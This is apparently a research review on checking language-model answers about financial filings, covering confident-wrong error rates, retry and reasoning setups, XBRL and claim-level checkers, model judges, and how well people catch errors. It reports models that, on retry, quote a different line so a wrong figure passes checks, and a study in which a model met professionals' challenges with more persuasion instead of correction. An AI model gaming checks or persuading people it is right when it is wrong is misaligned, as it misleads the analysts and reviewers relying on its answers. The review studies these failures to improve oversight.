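One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months ended September 30, 2025. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model, answered −2,874 million, cited page 48 and quoted this line:

```
Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145
```

The answer passed every check because the model had received page 48, the line appears on that page word for word, and it contains 2,874. But the answer key gives 3,145, so the model had taken its figure from another column and reported a decrease instead of an increase.

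The quote has no headings, so neither a program nor a person can tell from it which period each figure covers. Guessing from the usual layout would be risky. Many 10-Qs print the three-month figures for this year and last year, then the nine-month figures for the same two years. In that order, the third figure would be for the nine months of 2025, and the model's answer would be correct. Either this table has a different order or the answer key is wrong, and a reviewer has to see the headings on the page to find out which.

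### What a user of the system sees

A count of errors per 1,000 questions understates the risk for a user who sees only the answers that pass. Qwen3.5-9B answered about 724 of the 875 answerable questions correctly and gave 36 confident-wrong answers:

wrong share = 36 / (724 + 36) = 36 / 760 = 4.7%

So about one passing answer in 21 is wrong, even with the best of these models. Across all ten, 944 of 6,237 passing answers are wrong, or 15.1%. OLMo-3-7B has fewer confident-wrong answers than most of the others, but only because so few of its answers pass. Nearly a third of its passing answers are wrong.

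These shares leave out figures that a model invented when the right response was "not found". Across the ten models, 73 such figures passed every check. This omission hardly affects Qwen3.5-9B, which correctly answered "not found" to 124 of the 125 questions.

In practice, the error rate depends on what analysts ask, and questions about segments or prose will probably raise it. Nandula always supplied the right page when there was one, so search errors would add to this rate.

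### Why retrying didn't help and reasoning did

In the retry setup, when an answer failed a check, the system told the model which check had failed and had it answer once more. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points but never reduced the number of confident-wrong answers, because those answers had passed every check and the system retried only answers that failed one.

Retrying can also create new confident-wrong answers. A model told that its quote doesn't contain its value can correct the value, or it can quote another line that happens to contain the wrong value. Phi-4 retried 177 answers, of which 31 became correct and 16 became confident-wrong. Across the ten models, retrying produced 204 more correct answers and 79 more confident-wrong ones. About 28% of the newly passing answers to answerable questions were wrong, compared with 15% of those that passed the first time.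 A system that retries should mark the answers that passed only after a retry, so reviewers can treat them with more suspicion.

Letting the model reason before it answered worked much better, reducing confident-wrong answers for all five main models that have a reasoning mode. The reduction was statistically significant for four. The share of passing answers that were wrong fell by roughly 40% to 50% for each of them, for example from 4.7% to 2.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.7% to 7.3% for gpt-oss-20b. Nandula did not test why, but one likely explanation is that the model can work out which column and unit it needs before it writes a value.

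Reasoning increased the average amount of generated text by a factor of 8 to 67. It raised accuracy for four models but lowered it for Qwen3.5-9B, from 82.7% to 74.6%. That model reached the limit of 8,192 tokens on 180 questions and gave no readable answer to 88 of them. On the answerable questions it finished, its accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 84.4% on the same questions without reasoning. The drop therefore came mainly from the token limit, which a firm could raise.

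### How far to trust these numbers

An AI assistant reviewed the benchmark's quality under Nandula's direction. It checked a sample of 100 questions in each of four rounds and passed 87, 76, 96 and 98 of them. Nandula revised the question builder after each of the first three rounds and froze the dataset after the fourth. Nandula did not personally verify the full sample or carry out a planned manual review of the error types.

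If 2% of the answerable questions are still faulty, that is about 18 questions. They would hardly change Phi-4's count of 151 confident-wrong answers, but could noticeably change Qwen3.5-9B's count of 36. The results also come from one prompt and one run per setup. The ranking of the setups is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

Nandula tested no frontier model, so these error rates don't apply to the systems that most large firms would use.

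### Results for frontier models

The closest comparison is *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions. It counted "right number, wrong account" errors, in which the figure matches the source but belongs to a different company, item, period or unit from the one in the answer. For calculated figures, the category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. These errors are close to confident-wrong answers under the first three checks.

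| Share of scored claims with this error | Financial statements | Executives' deferred pay | Form 13F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.7% | 0.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.4% | 6.2% | 34.3% |

The two leading models made very few of these errors on financial statements. The percentages correspond to about six claims for Claude and two for GPT-6 Astra, so the difference means little. The errors are the same kinds that Nandula found. Claude read a pay figure of $542 in a JPMorgan filing as $0.54 million. DeepSeek took Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt from a first-quarter report when the question was about the end of the fiscal year.

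Form 13F, in which large investment managers list their shareholdings, was much harder. Asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing gives that number for one firm in the group, but the group's total was 2,854,645. Some of these errors may come from the search, which allowed each model only six keyword queries, with five chunks each. In a separate test, a search with the same limits found all the necessary chunks for only 57% of questions.

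Checking that a value appears in the source finds few errors with models as good as Claude. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, 99.0% of Claude's claims passed this check. Of the 110 Claude claims that failed at least one check, 90 had the right number but gave it the wrong meaning.

The results depend heavily on the automatic scorer. When the researchers fixed its mistakes, the share of Claude's claims scored as having the right meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers had not changed. The scorer also left 36.8% of the claims in Claude's reports unscored, mostly because the cited source had no figure to compare. These rates therefore cannot be compared directly with the 4.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, but they suggest that frontier models do better on ordinary financial statements.

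### Comparing the answer with the XBRL tag

An XBRL tag could expose the Bank of America error because it records the period as well as the value. The difficulty is finding the right tag for the question. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes the item, period, unit and any formula.
2. Software looks for tagged figures that match, and takes their values from the tags instead of the model's answer.
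3. If the question needs a calculation, software takes the formula from the question, from the filer's own list of which items add up to which totals, from a register of standard definitions or from the filing's text.
4. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of equations can all be true, compares the result with the answer and allows for rounding.

The system accepts the answer if everything agrees, rejects it if anything conflicts, and makes no decision if it can't find the tags or formula. These are its results on answers written by GPT-5.5.

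| Test | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| FinanceBench (numerical questions) | 67 | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA (numerical questions) | 403 | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

Across six answer models and three tests, the system accepted no answer that the researchers knew to be wrong. This is much better than quote checking, but the tests favor the system. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same filer-declared totals that the system uses for checking. They also wrote 19 of the register's 59 definitions for FinanceBench. The system accepted only 34 answers on FinanceBench, so the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as about 10%.

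The false rejections matter mostly because someone has to review them. Some arose when the system checked an answer against the wrong tag, for example by comparing a correct answer for fiscal year 2025 with figures for 2026.

When a figure has an XBRL tag, it may be better to use the tag from the start. The model can choose the item and period while software copies the value and scale. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which giving models XBRL data virtually eliminated scale errors, the largest group of errors in Nandula's results. Tags also make the evidence easier to find. In *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, search returned 97.7% of the necessary facts from XBRL, compared with 82.4% for keyword search over HTML.

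### What XBRL checks can't cover

Many figures have no tag, including most of those in management's discussion of the results and in the tables of executives' deferred pay that Zhu and colleagues used. The SEC report counts 55 forms, schedules and statements under the main disclosure laws, 12 of which require no machine-readable data. Filing-Evidence takes its answers from tags, so even its questions about prose cover only tagged numbers.

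Some figures aren't stated in the filing and must be calculated. For example, an analyst usually has to work out fourth-quarter revenue by subtracting revenue for the first nine months from revenue for the full year. Of the 420 financial-statement values in NumTrace, 104 are calculated. A program can compare the inputs with their tags, but the result may not have a tag.

Company-specific tags leave another gap in machine checking. A filer may create its own tag when the standard list has no suitable one, according to *U.S. GAAP* (2024), an SEC staff analysis of these tags. Such a tag still records a value, a unit and a period, but a program that looks for a standard item won't find it, and two companies may use different tags for the same thing. Company-specific tags averaged 17% of tags in 2024, down from 18% in 2023, according to XBRL US (2025), the consortium that supports the standard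 in the United States. The rate was also 18% in 2017, so the share is falling slowly, if at all.

Some of these tags are unnecessary. In a reminder to filers, the SEC (2024) noted that some companies had created their own tags for certain credit losses even though a standard tag was available.

Filers also make mistakes in their tags. XBRL US tracks errors in filings that EDGAR has already accepted, including wrong items, wrong signs and percentages above 1,000%. *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, by the law firm Cooley, includes wrong scales and wrong dates or segments. Models make much the same mistakes, but a program that checks their answers against a faulty tag can reject a correct answer.

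It is hard to say how common such errors are. XBRL US (2016) reported that the errors covered by its first set of validation rules fell by 64% between early 2015 and early 2016, but this doesn't give the share of tagged figures that are wrong. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) had to drop 7 of 50 S&P 500 companies from a dataset because they used non-standard tags or lacked key items, which gives a rough indication of how often tags cause trouble. When an answer and a tag disagree, it therefore makes sense to show both to a person instead of assuming that the tag is right.

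### Recomputing the figure

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, give an example of correct arithmetic on incomplete inputs, about Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025. The answer was 8,946 million dollars, which is the correct sum of four figures in the filing:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

A program that only repeats this addition will accept it. A program can find the missing item by using the formula in the company's own XBRL data, which defines the total as the sum of five items. The fifth is inventory, at 4,804, which brings the total to 13,750.

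Arithmetic was rarely the problem in the 190 wrong answers from financial agents that Guan and colleagues sorted by cause:

| Main cause | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that aren't comparable | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or outdated period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic or sign | 2 | 1.1% |

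In one answer with a wrong definition, the agent gave the share of Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment as 19.1%. It had divided by total company revenue, but it should have divided by the revenue of all reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. Repeating the division would not reveal this mistake. A single call to a language model assigned the causes of the errors and no person checked them, so each cause's exact share of the errors is uncertain. However, arithmetic could be a major cause only if the model badly undercounted it.

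Their own checker, FinVerify, tests an answer's source, period, unit, arithmetic and definition. Of the 96 wrong numerical answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to the XBRLFiling questions, it rejected 94 and accepted one. It did much worse on two other sets of questions, for which it had only a passage and a table. On one, it accepted 49 wrong answers and rejected 25, and on the other it accepted 43 and rejected 4. Most of the checker's ability to catch wrong answers therefore seems to come from the XBRL data.

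### FinGround: checking an answer claim by claim

A long answer can contain several figures, some right and some wrong. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits each answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, so that each type gets a suitable check.

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Match with a table cell |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Compare the periods |
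| Entity and attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the name with the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Recompute the change |
| Regulatory | A reference to an SEC rule | Look up the rule |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Rebuild the formula |

For a computational claim, the system picks a formula from 47 templates, finds the inputs in the table cells and calculates the result. If an answer gave Services' operating margin as 21.5%, the system would find operating profit of 54 and revenue of 268, calculate 20.1% and mark the claim as contradicted, because it allows a difference of only 0.5% for rounding. If it used the misread revenue of 2,681, it would mark even a correct answer as contradicted.

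The system labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. It then rewrites the contradicted and unverifiable ones and adds a citation to the paragraph or table cell. Rewriting introduced a new error in 4.1% of the 300 rewritten claims the researchers evaluated. The system can also remove bad claims without replacing them, which seems safer when a person will review the answer anyway.

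Guo and colleagues, who also tried the system with analysts, first tested it on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims. They built this test because two earlier benchmarks, PHANTOM and FAITH (both 2025), don't label individual claims. PHANTOM tests whether models can detect false statements in answers about long financial documents, and FAITH tests whether models misstate what is in financial tables. Panda reports that leading models' accuracy on FAITH fell from 95.6% on simple lookups to nearly zero on calculations with several variables, which is another reason to let software do the arithmetic.

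FinGround's detector had a precision of 92.7%, meaning that this share of the claims it flagged were really false. Its recall was 90.2%, so it missed about one false claim in ten. F1 here combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 92.7 × 90.2 / (92.7 + 90.2) = 91.4%

Recall fell to 71.4% when the false value was within 5% of the true one. This estimate is based on only 50 claims, so the real figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. But such small errors are important in finance because many items change by less than 5% from one year to the next, so a figure from the wrong year may be this close to the correct one. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every numerical claim when small errors would have serious consequences.

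The test answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which are several generations old. F1 was three to four points lower on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also old. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are probably harder to detect, and 91.4% is likely too high for their answers.

### Using one model to judge another

A second language model can read the question, answer and evidence, then accept or reject the answer. This method is easy to set up and works on claims without a tag or formula. Guan and colleagues tried it with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge.

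| Test | Wrong answers that the judge accepted | Correct answers that the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers from financial agents | 120 of 190 | 12 of 167 |
| FinanceBench (numerical questions) | 10 of 22 | 22 of 45 |
| FinQA | 26 of 93 | 333 of 483 |
| TAT-QA | 15 of 54 | 338 of 541 |
| XBRLFiling | 4 of 96 | 247 of 501 |

The judge was too lenient with long answers and far too strict with short calculations. Of the long answers it accepted, 44% were wrong, compared with 53% if a user had accepted everything. The comparison with FinVerify is somewhat unfair because the judge didn't have access to the underlying 10-K tables or the full filings. A larger model with the same evidence might do considerably better.

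Better answers can also be harder to judge. When GPT-5.5 answered 67 FinanceBench questions in Hall and colleagues' tests, the model judge accepted nine wrong answers. Its reported precision and accuracy imply that only ten answers were wrong, so it caught one. Its overall accuracy of 86.6% is misleading, because accepting every answer would have scored 85.1%.

Panda found the opposite problem when it asked models whether sets of financial statements were consistent. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the statements that had none. The prompt gave the models a checklist of accounting relationships, which may have led them to report errors that weren't there.

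A firm should therefore use its own questions to test a judge, include both correct and wrong answers, and report the error rate for each separately. The wrong answers should include figures from the neighboring column and figures off by a factor of 1,000, because these pass the simpler checks. The judge also needs the original page or the full header path. With only the quoted Bank of America line, it has no more basis for choosing a column than the model that wrote the answer.

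## How well people catch errors when they check

Manual checking catches an error only if a reviewer opens the source and then notices that it disagrees with the answer. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer marks as wrong. If reviewers choose which answers to check at random, the two steps multiply:

share of errors caught = share of answers checked × detection rate

A reviewer who checks half the answers and detects 74% of the errors in them catches 37% of all errors. Researchers use the term "over-reliance" for accepting a system's output when it is wrong, which can happen because a reviewer doesn't check an answer or because they check it and miss the error.

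### How often people open a cited source

Three studies recorded what people did with cited sources instead of asking them about it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied a month of browsing by 900 US adults, including what they did after seeing an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary above the search results. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated their trust in the answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots.

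| Study | What counted as checking | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in the AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovering over a reference or clicking it | Below 25% on every chatbot; on ChatGPT, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking |

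Even the students, whose whole task was to judge accuracy, did not check most of the references. They still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

The 9.8% probably overstates how often people read a source, since they can see a web address without reading the page. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. They checked 193 answers, an average of just over two of the ten each person received.

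Analysts probably follow links more often than these rates indicate, because a wrong answer matters more to them than to someone asking a chatbot why leaves change color, one of the questions in the student study. The Google figure also leaves out any cited sources beyond the first three. But the results show that putting a link beside an answer doesn't ensure that anyone will open it.

### Citations raise trust even when nobody opens them

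Ding and colleagues randomly varied the citations. Some people saw none, and others saw one or five. The citations were either web pages that a search had found for that answer or pages taken at random from other people's questions.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with none. This gain disappeared when people checked the random citations. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. A useless citation thus seems to persuade mainly people who don't check it. In a system for filings, a citation to page 48 would look equally convincing to them whether or not that page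 supports the figure.

Trust was also lower for the answers that people checked, even after the researchers accounted for random citations. Participants chose which answers to check, so they may have picked the ones they already doubted, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result. The lower trust therefore doesn't establish that checking makes people more skeptical.

### Who checks, and why

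People say they check much more often than these recordings suggest. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. A person who checks one answer in ten can accurately report checking "sometimes", and many people check by running a new search without opening the cited link. Some respondents may also have exaggerated how often they check.

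The reasons people gave for checking or not checking help predict what analysts will do. People checked because they had seen mistakes before, were responsible for the result, had to under company policy, or didn't want to send a client something wrong. People who didn't check said the task was unimportant, the answers had usually been right, or checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time.

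About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This is a poor rule for financial figures, because wrong answers stated confidently rarely look suspicious.

People seem to check more when they are answerable to someone else. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, a 2026 study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, workers described checking as necessary, especially when they were accountable to outsiders. One sales and marketing lead still had to do research to find references that would "defend" what the AI had produced. An analyst whose name is on a report is in a similar position, so there is reason to expect analysts to check more than people searching Google do.

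Past experience of errors may matter too. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across fake case citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one. It is unclear which causes which, because students who check more will also find more fakes.

If bad experiences do prompt people to check, they will check less as models improve. In the NumTrace tests described earlier, 1.8% of Claude Opus 5.5's scored claims about financial statements had the right number but the wrong meaning. At that rate, a reviewer who checked 50 claims perfectly would have about a 40% chance of finding no such error (0.982^50 = 0.40). A reviewer who found none might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that checking was a waste of time.

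### Warnings, feedback and rewards

The easiest way to encourage checking is a general notice that AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, in a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

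A warning can also make people more cautious without making them better at spotting errors. In an experiment covered by the review, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. A reviewer who becomes more cautious in this way will reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

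More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues, also in the review, told users where an AI system tended to fail, and this improved error detection on three kinds of task. Respondents to a survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked vague statements that AI makes mistakes. They preferred instructions to check the results, and some wanted to know exactly how to check.

Specific warnings don't always work, however. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The warning made students significantly more likely to check summaries but had no significant effect on the math answers, which they still rarely checked. Some students said they already trusted the AI's math, and some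 blamed the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a real deadline. Calculated figures in finance may go unchecked for similar reasons, since deadlines are tight and a result such as "20.1%" looks precise.

Feedback on each item and cash for correct answers both reduced people's deference to faulty AI in an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, but neither eliminated it, according to Scientific American.

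For filings, a useful warning would probably identify the specific risk in the answer, such as a table with both three-month and nine-month columns, or a figure the system calculated using a denominator the reviewer should check. The source and calculation records already contain this information. None of these experiments tested such warnings on analysts, so a firm would need to try them out.

### An experiment with three kinds of evidence

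The form of the evidence makes a large difference once people look at it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recruited 162 US adults online and randomly assigned them to three groups of 54. Each person judged 15 AI-generated answers about three science news articles on threatened animals. For each article, the answers covered the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

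On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a language model write plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the right ones in format and level of detail. For example, one study took place in Scotland, and the wrong answer put it in Alberta, Canada.

The groups differed only in the evidence they could open beside each answer:

- The first group had the full article as a PDF, which they could search.
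- The second had the three paragraphs that BM25, the keyword-search formula, ranked as most relevant to the answer.
- The third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

| Measure | Full PDF | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
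| Confidence in own judgment (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The groups had similar overall accuracy, with no statistically significant differences. Acceptance rates are more informative here, because someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 70% of the time. People with AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct. A firm that looked only at accuracy and time would still choose the AI explanations.

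### Calculating the detection rates

The published accuracy and acceptance figures are enough to calculate how many wrong answers each group caught. Let *d* be the detection rate and *c* the share of right answers that people accepted. People judge correctly when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so:

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d

They accept an answer either correctly or by missing an error, so:

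acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *c*:

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6d − 0.3

d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the full PDF, this gives 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715) / 0.6 = 0.737. Adding the two equations instead gives c = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4. The share of right answers that people wrongly rejected is 1 − c.

| Evidence | Wrong answers caught (calculated) | Right answers rejected (calculated) |
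|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 73.7% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 80.7% | 15.9% |
| AI explanation | 40.5% | 1.9% |

People who saw the AI explanation accepted about six in ten wrong answers. Their overall accuracy held up only because they also accepted nearly all the right ones.

Irons and colleagues also chart accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and the statistics they report with the chart fit this calculation. The explanation group did significantly worse than both others, by 1.18 standard deviations against the PDF group and 1.78 against the passages group. The calculated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points, respectively. If both sets of figures are right, individual scores within a group typically varied by 23 to 28 points, which is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

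The calculation assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, which was the average. The results aren't very sensitive to this assumption. If the share had been 33%, the detection rates would be 72%, 78% and 41%.

The advantage of passages over the PDF is less certain than the harm from explanations. The passages group also rejected more right answers, so it may just have been stricter. One possible reason is that the search query included the AI's answer. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to reject an answer when three paragraphs didn't settle whether it was right.

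### How far these rates apply to analysts

The participants were members of the public reading short news articles. Analysts should have an advantage because they know what operating profit is and have more reason to care about mistakes. But their documents are much harder to check, because a filing can run to 200 pages and its tables can have merged column headings.

The researchers also excluded and replaced people who repeatedly failed to open the evidence. The 74% is therefore a rate for people who looked at the evidence. To estimate the rate in practice, it has to be multiplied by the share of answers that reviewers check.

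Errors were also common, at nearly one answer in three, which gave reviewers good reason to stay alert. When errors are rare, attention may drop, and even if it doesn't, false alarms will outnumber real catches. In Nandula's tests, described earlier, 760 of Qwen3.5-9B's answers to answerable questions passed the automatic checks, and 36 of them were wrong. A reviewer working at the full-PDF rates would catch about 27 of the 36 but would also reject about 66 of the 724 right answers. About 70% of the rejections would be mistakes, so a rejected figure should be checked again before anyone changes it.

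For these reasons, the 74% figure is a poor estimate for any particular team of analysts. The finding that an AI explanation can greatly reduce how often people catch errors is more likely to apply to such a team, because other experiments had similar results.

### Why the AI explanations misled people

Part of the problem was how Irons and colleagues produced the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. Sometimes it still said that a wrong answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations in. So the experiment mostly tested explanations written to defend the answer, which participants had reason to think came from an independent checker.

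A model told to look for errors might have done less harm. However, Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources made them rely less on wrong ones. One likely reason is that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

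Arguing with the model is also a poor substitute for opening the filing. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), a Harvard study found that when professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in AI output, the model responded with more persuasion instead of a correction.

People also don't seem to notice when evidence has misled them. In the CSIRO experiment, confidence was nearly the same in all three groups, although one group caught about half as many errors as the others. That group also trusted the AI more, even though the answers were no better. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a study of people solving problems with AI, found that participants consistently overestimated how well they could identify wrong solutions.

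People are somewhat better at sensing when a task is hard than at judging whether they caught the errors. In a related pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), participants' self-rated ability to verify results fell from 86.4% on simple problems to 59.1% on complex ones. A manager can therefore learn much more by asking analysts which answers were hard to check than by asking whether they caught the errors.

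### Checking an analysis

For some answers, a reviewer has to judge whether the method was right, which can't be done by comparing one number with one page. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this kind of checking with people who work in marketing, sales or business development and have no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI system analyzed 27 weeks of sales data for a fictional television company, and participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results.

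To encourage careful checking, the researchers told participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to restate its methods in their own words, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Even so, the ten participants in the first survey did not consistently detect any flaw, and everyone missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision.

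Participants needed no technical knowledge to notice many of these flaws. In one task, the AI had to find the effect of prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is a basic idea in marketing.

Participants were better at spotting something wrong on the page than something missing from it. This is a concern for calculated figures in filings. For example, the Texas Instruments total left out inventory, but every number a reviewer could see there was right.

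In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu split the AI's account into clearly separated steps. Eight of nine people noticed the pricing flaw. When the account also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it, perhaps because the technical alternatives distracted them. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks.

The samples were tiny, the AI was Llama 3.1 70B, which is well behind current models, and participants couldn't see the code. The results are better evidence of how people review an unfamiliar method than of how often today's systems get one wrong. Still, they support showing a calculation as a short series of steps and leaving out long discussions of other possible methods.

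### Evidence from financial professionals

Very few controlled experiments seem to measure how many AI errors accountants, auditors or financial analysts catch. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) groups auditing research into three areas: making audits more efficient, frameworks for using language models in audits, and differences in how auditors and AI systems reason. None of these areas is about auditors catching AI mistakes.

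More recent work often assumes that professionals will catch errors. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on the working papers that auditors prepare and concludes that the agents can complete substantial portions, but professionals still need to review the results. This finding is about the quality of the agents' work and doesn't show how many of the remaining errors a reviewer would find.

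The closest evidence on filings is a trial of FinGround, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one. Guo and colleagues had 24 equity research and compliance analysts at one financial firm use it for four weeks. The analysts asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings (10-Ks and 10-Qs).

The analysts strongly preferred citations to a table cell, such as "Table 3, Row: Operating Income, Col: FY2024", over citations to a paragraph. Guo and colleagues say cell citations cut checking time from minutes to seconds. This is plausible, but the trial relied on the analysts' own reports and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much time they saved or whether they caught more errors.

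Analysts most valued the feature that stated the exact conflict, for example that the source gives $4.2 billion while the answer gives $4.8 billion. This is also an AI explanation, but unlike the justifications in the CSIRO experiment, it gives readers two numbers to compare with the filing. But it can help only when the system has detected a conflict, and readers get no such alert when the system marks a wrong answer as supported.

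### What the 27 known misses can and can't reveal

During the trial, analysts flagged 27 errors that FinGround had missed, and Guo and colleagues report a false negative rate of 3.8%. Those 27 errors are 1.5% of the 1,847 questions, so the reported rate is not a share of the questions. If 27 is 3.8% of the total, the total is about 710, a number the paper doesn't explain.

A false negative rate normally means the share of all false claims that a detector misses. On that reading, there were about 710 known false claims, and the system caught about 683 of them. The total of 710 fits another figure in the paper. The system's rewriting stage ran on about 38% of questions, which would be about 700 questions in the trial if the same share applied there. But the match could be a coincidence, so the 3.8% false negative rate is hard to use without a definition.

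Whatever the total is, 27 is a count of errors that got past the system and that an analyst then caught. If an error got past both, nobody recorded it. The number of such errors depends on the analysts' detection rate, which the trial did not measure:

errors that got past the system = errors that analysts caught / share that analysts catch

The analysts' 27 reports could result from different numbers of these errors. If the analysts caught 74% of them, there were about 36 or 37, and about 10 went unnoticed. If they caught 40%, there were about 67, and 40 went unnoticed. If they checked only one answer in ten and caught 74% of the errors in those, there were about 365.

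A low count of reported errors can mean either that the system is good or that nobody is checking. To tell which, a firm needs some answers that it independently knows to be right or wrong, for example because it planted errors or had a second person look up the figures without seeing the AI's answer.

The same problem affects the finding about calculated figures. Wrong calculated figures made up 15 of the system's 27 known misses (56%), although computational claims were only 13.8% of the claims in FinGround's main test set. Guo and colleagues cite the 56% when they describe these errors as the hardest for people to catch, but people did catch these 15. The percentage is evidence that the system struggled with calculations, partly because its search had not returned the inputs. Calculated errors may well be hard for people too, as the Boston University and marketing studies suggest, but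 showing this would require data that include the errors analysts overlooked.

Guo and colleagues worry that analysts who come to trust the system will check less and catch fewer of its misses. They recommend periodic spot-checks. They describe the results as qualitative signals from an uncontrolled trial, which seems right.

### Where manual checking works well

People can check AI answers quite well when the source is easy to reach and the claim is simple. In the CSIRO experiment, researchers separately analyzed answers about two short facts, the study's location and the technology it used. Accuracy on these did not differ significantly between the three groups, so even the one-sided explanations did not clearly reduce it.

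The groups differed in accuracy on lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding. People with the full PDF were significantly more accurate than people with AI explanations. They also scored higher than people with retrieved passages, though not significantly. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense because a few paragraphs can easily leave out something that a summary should have included.

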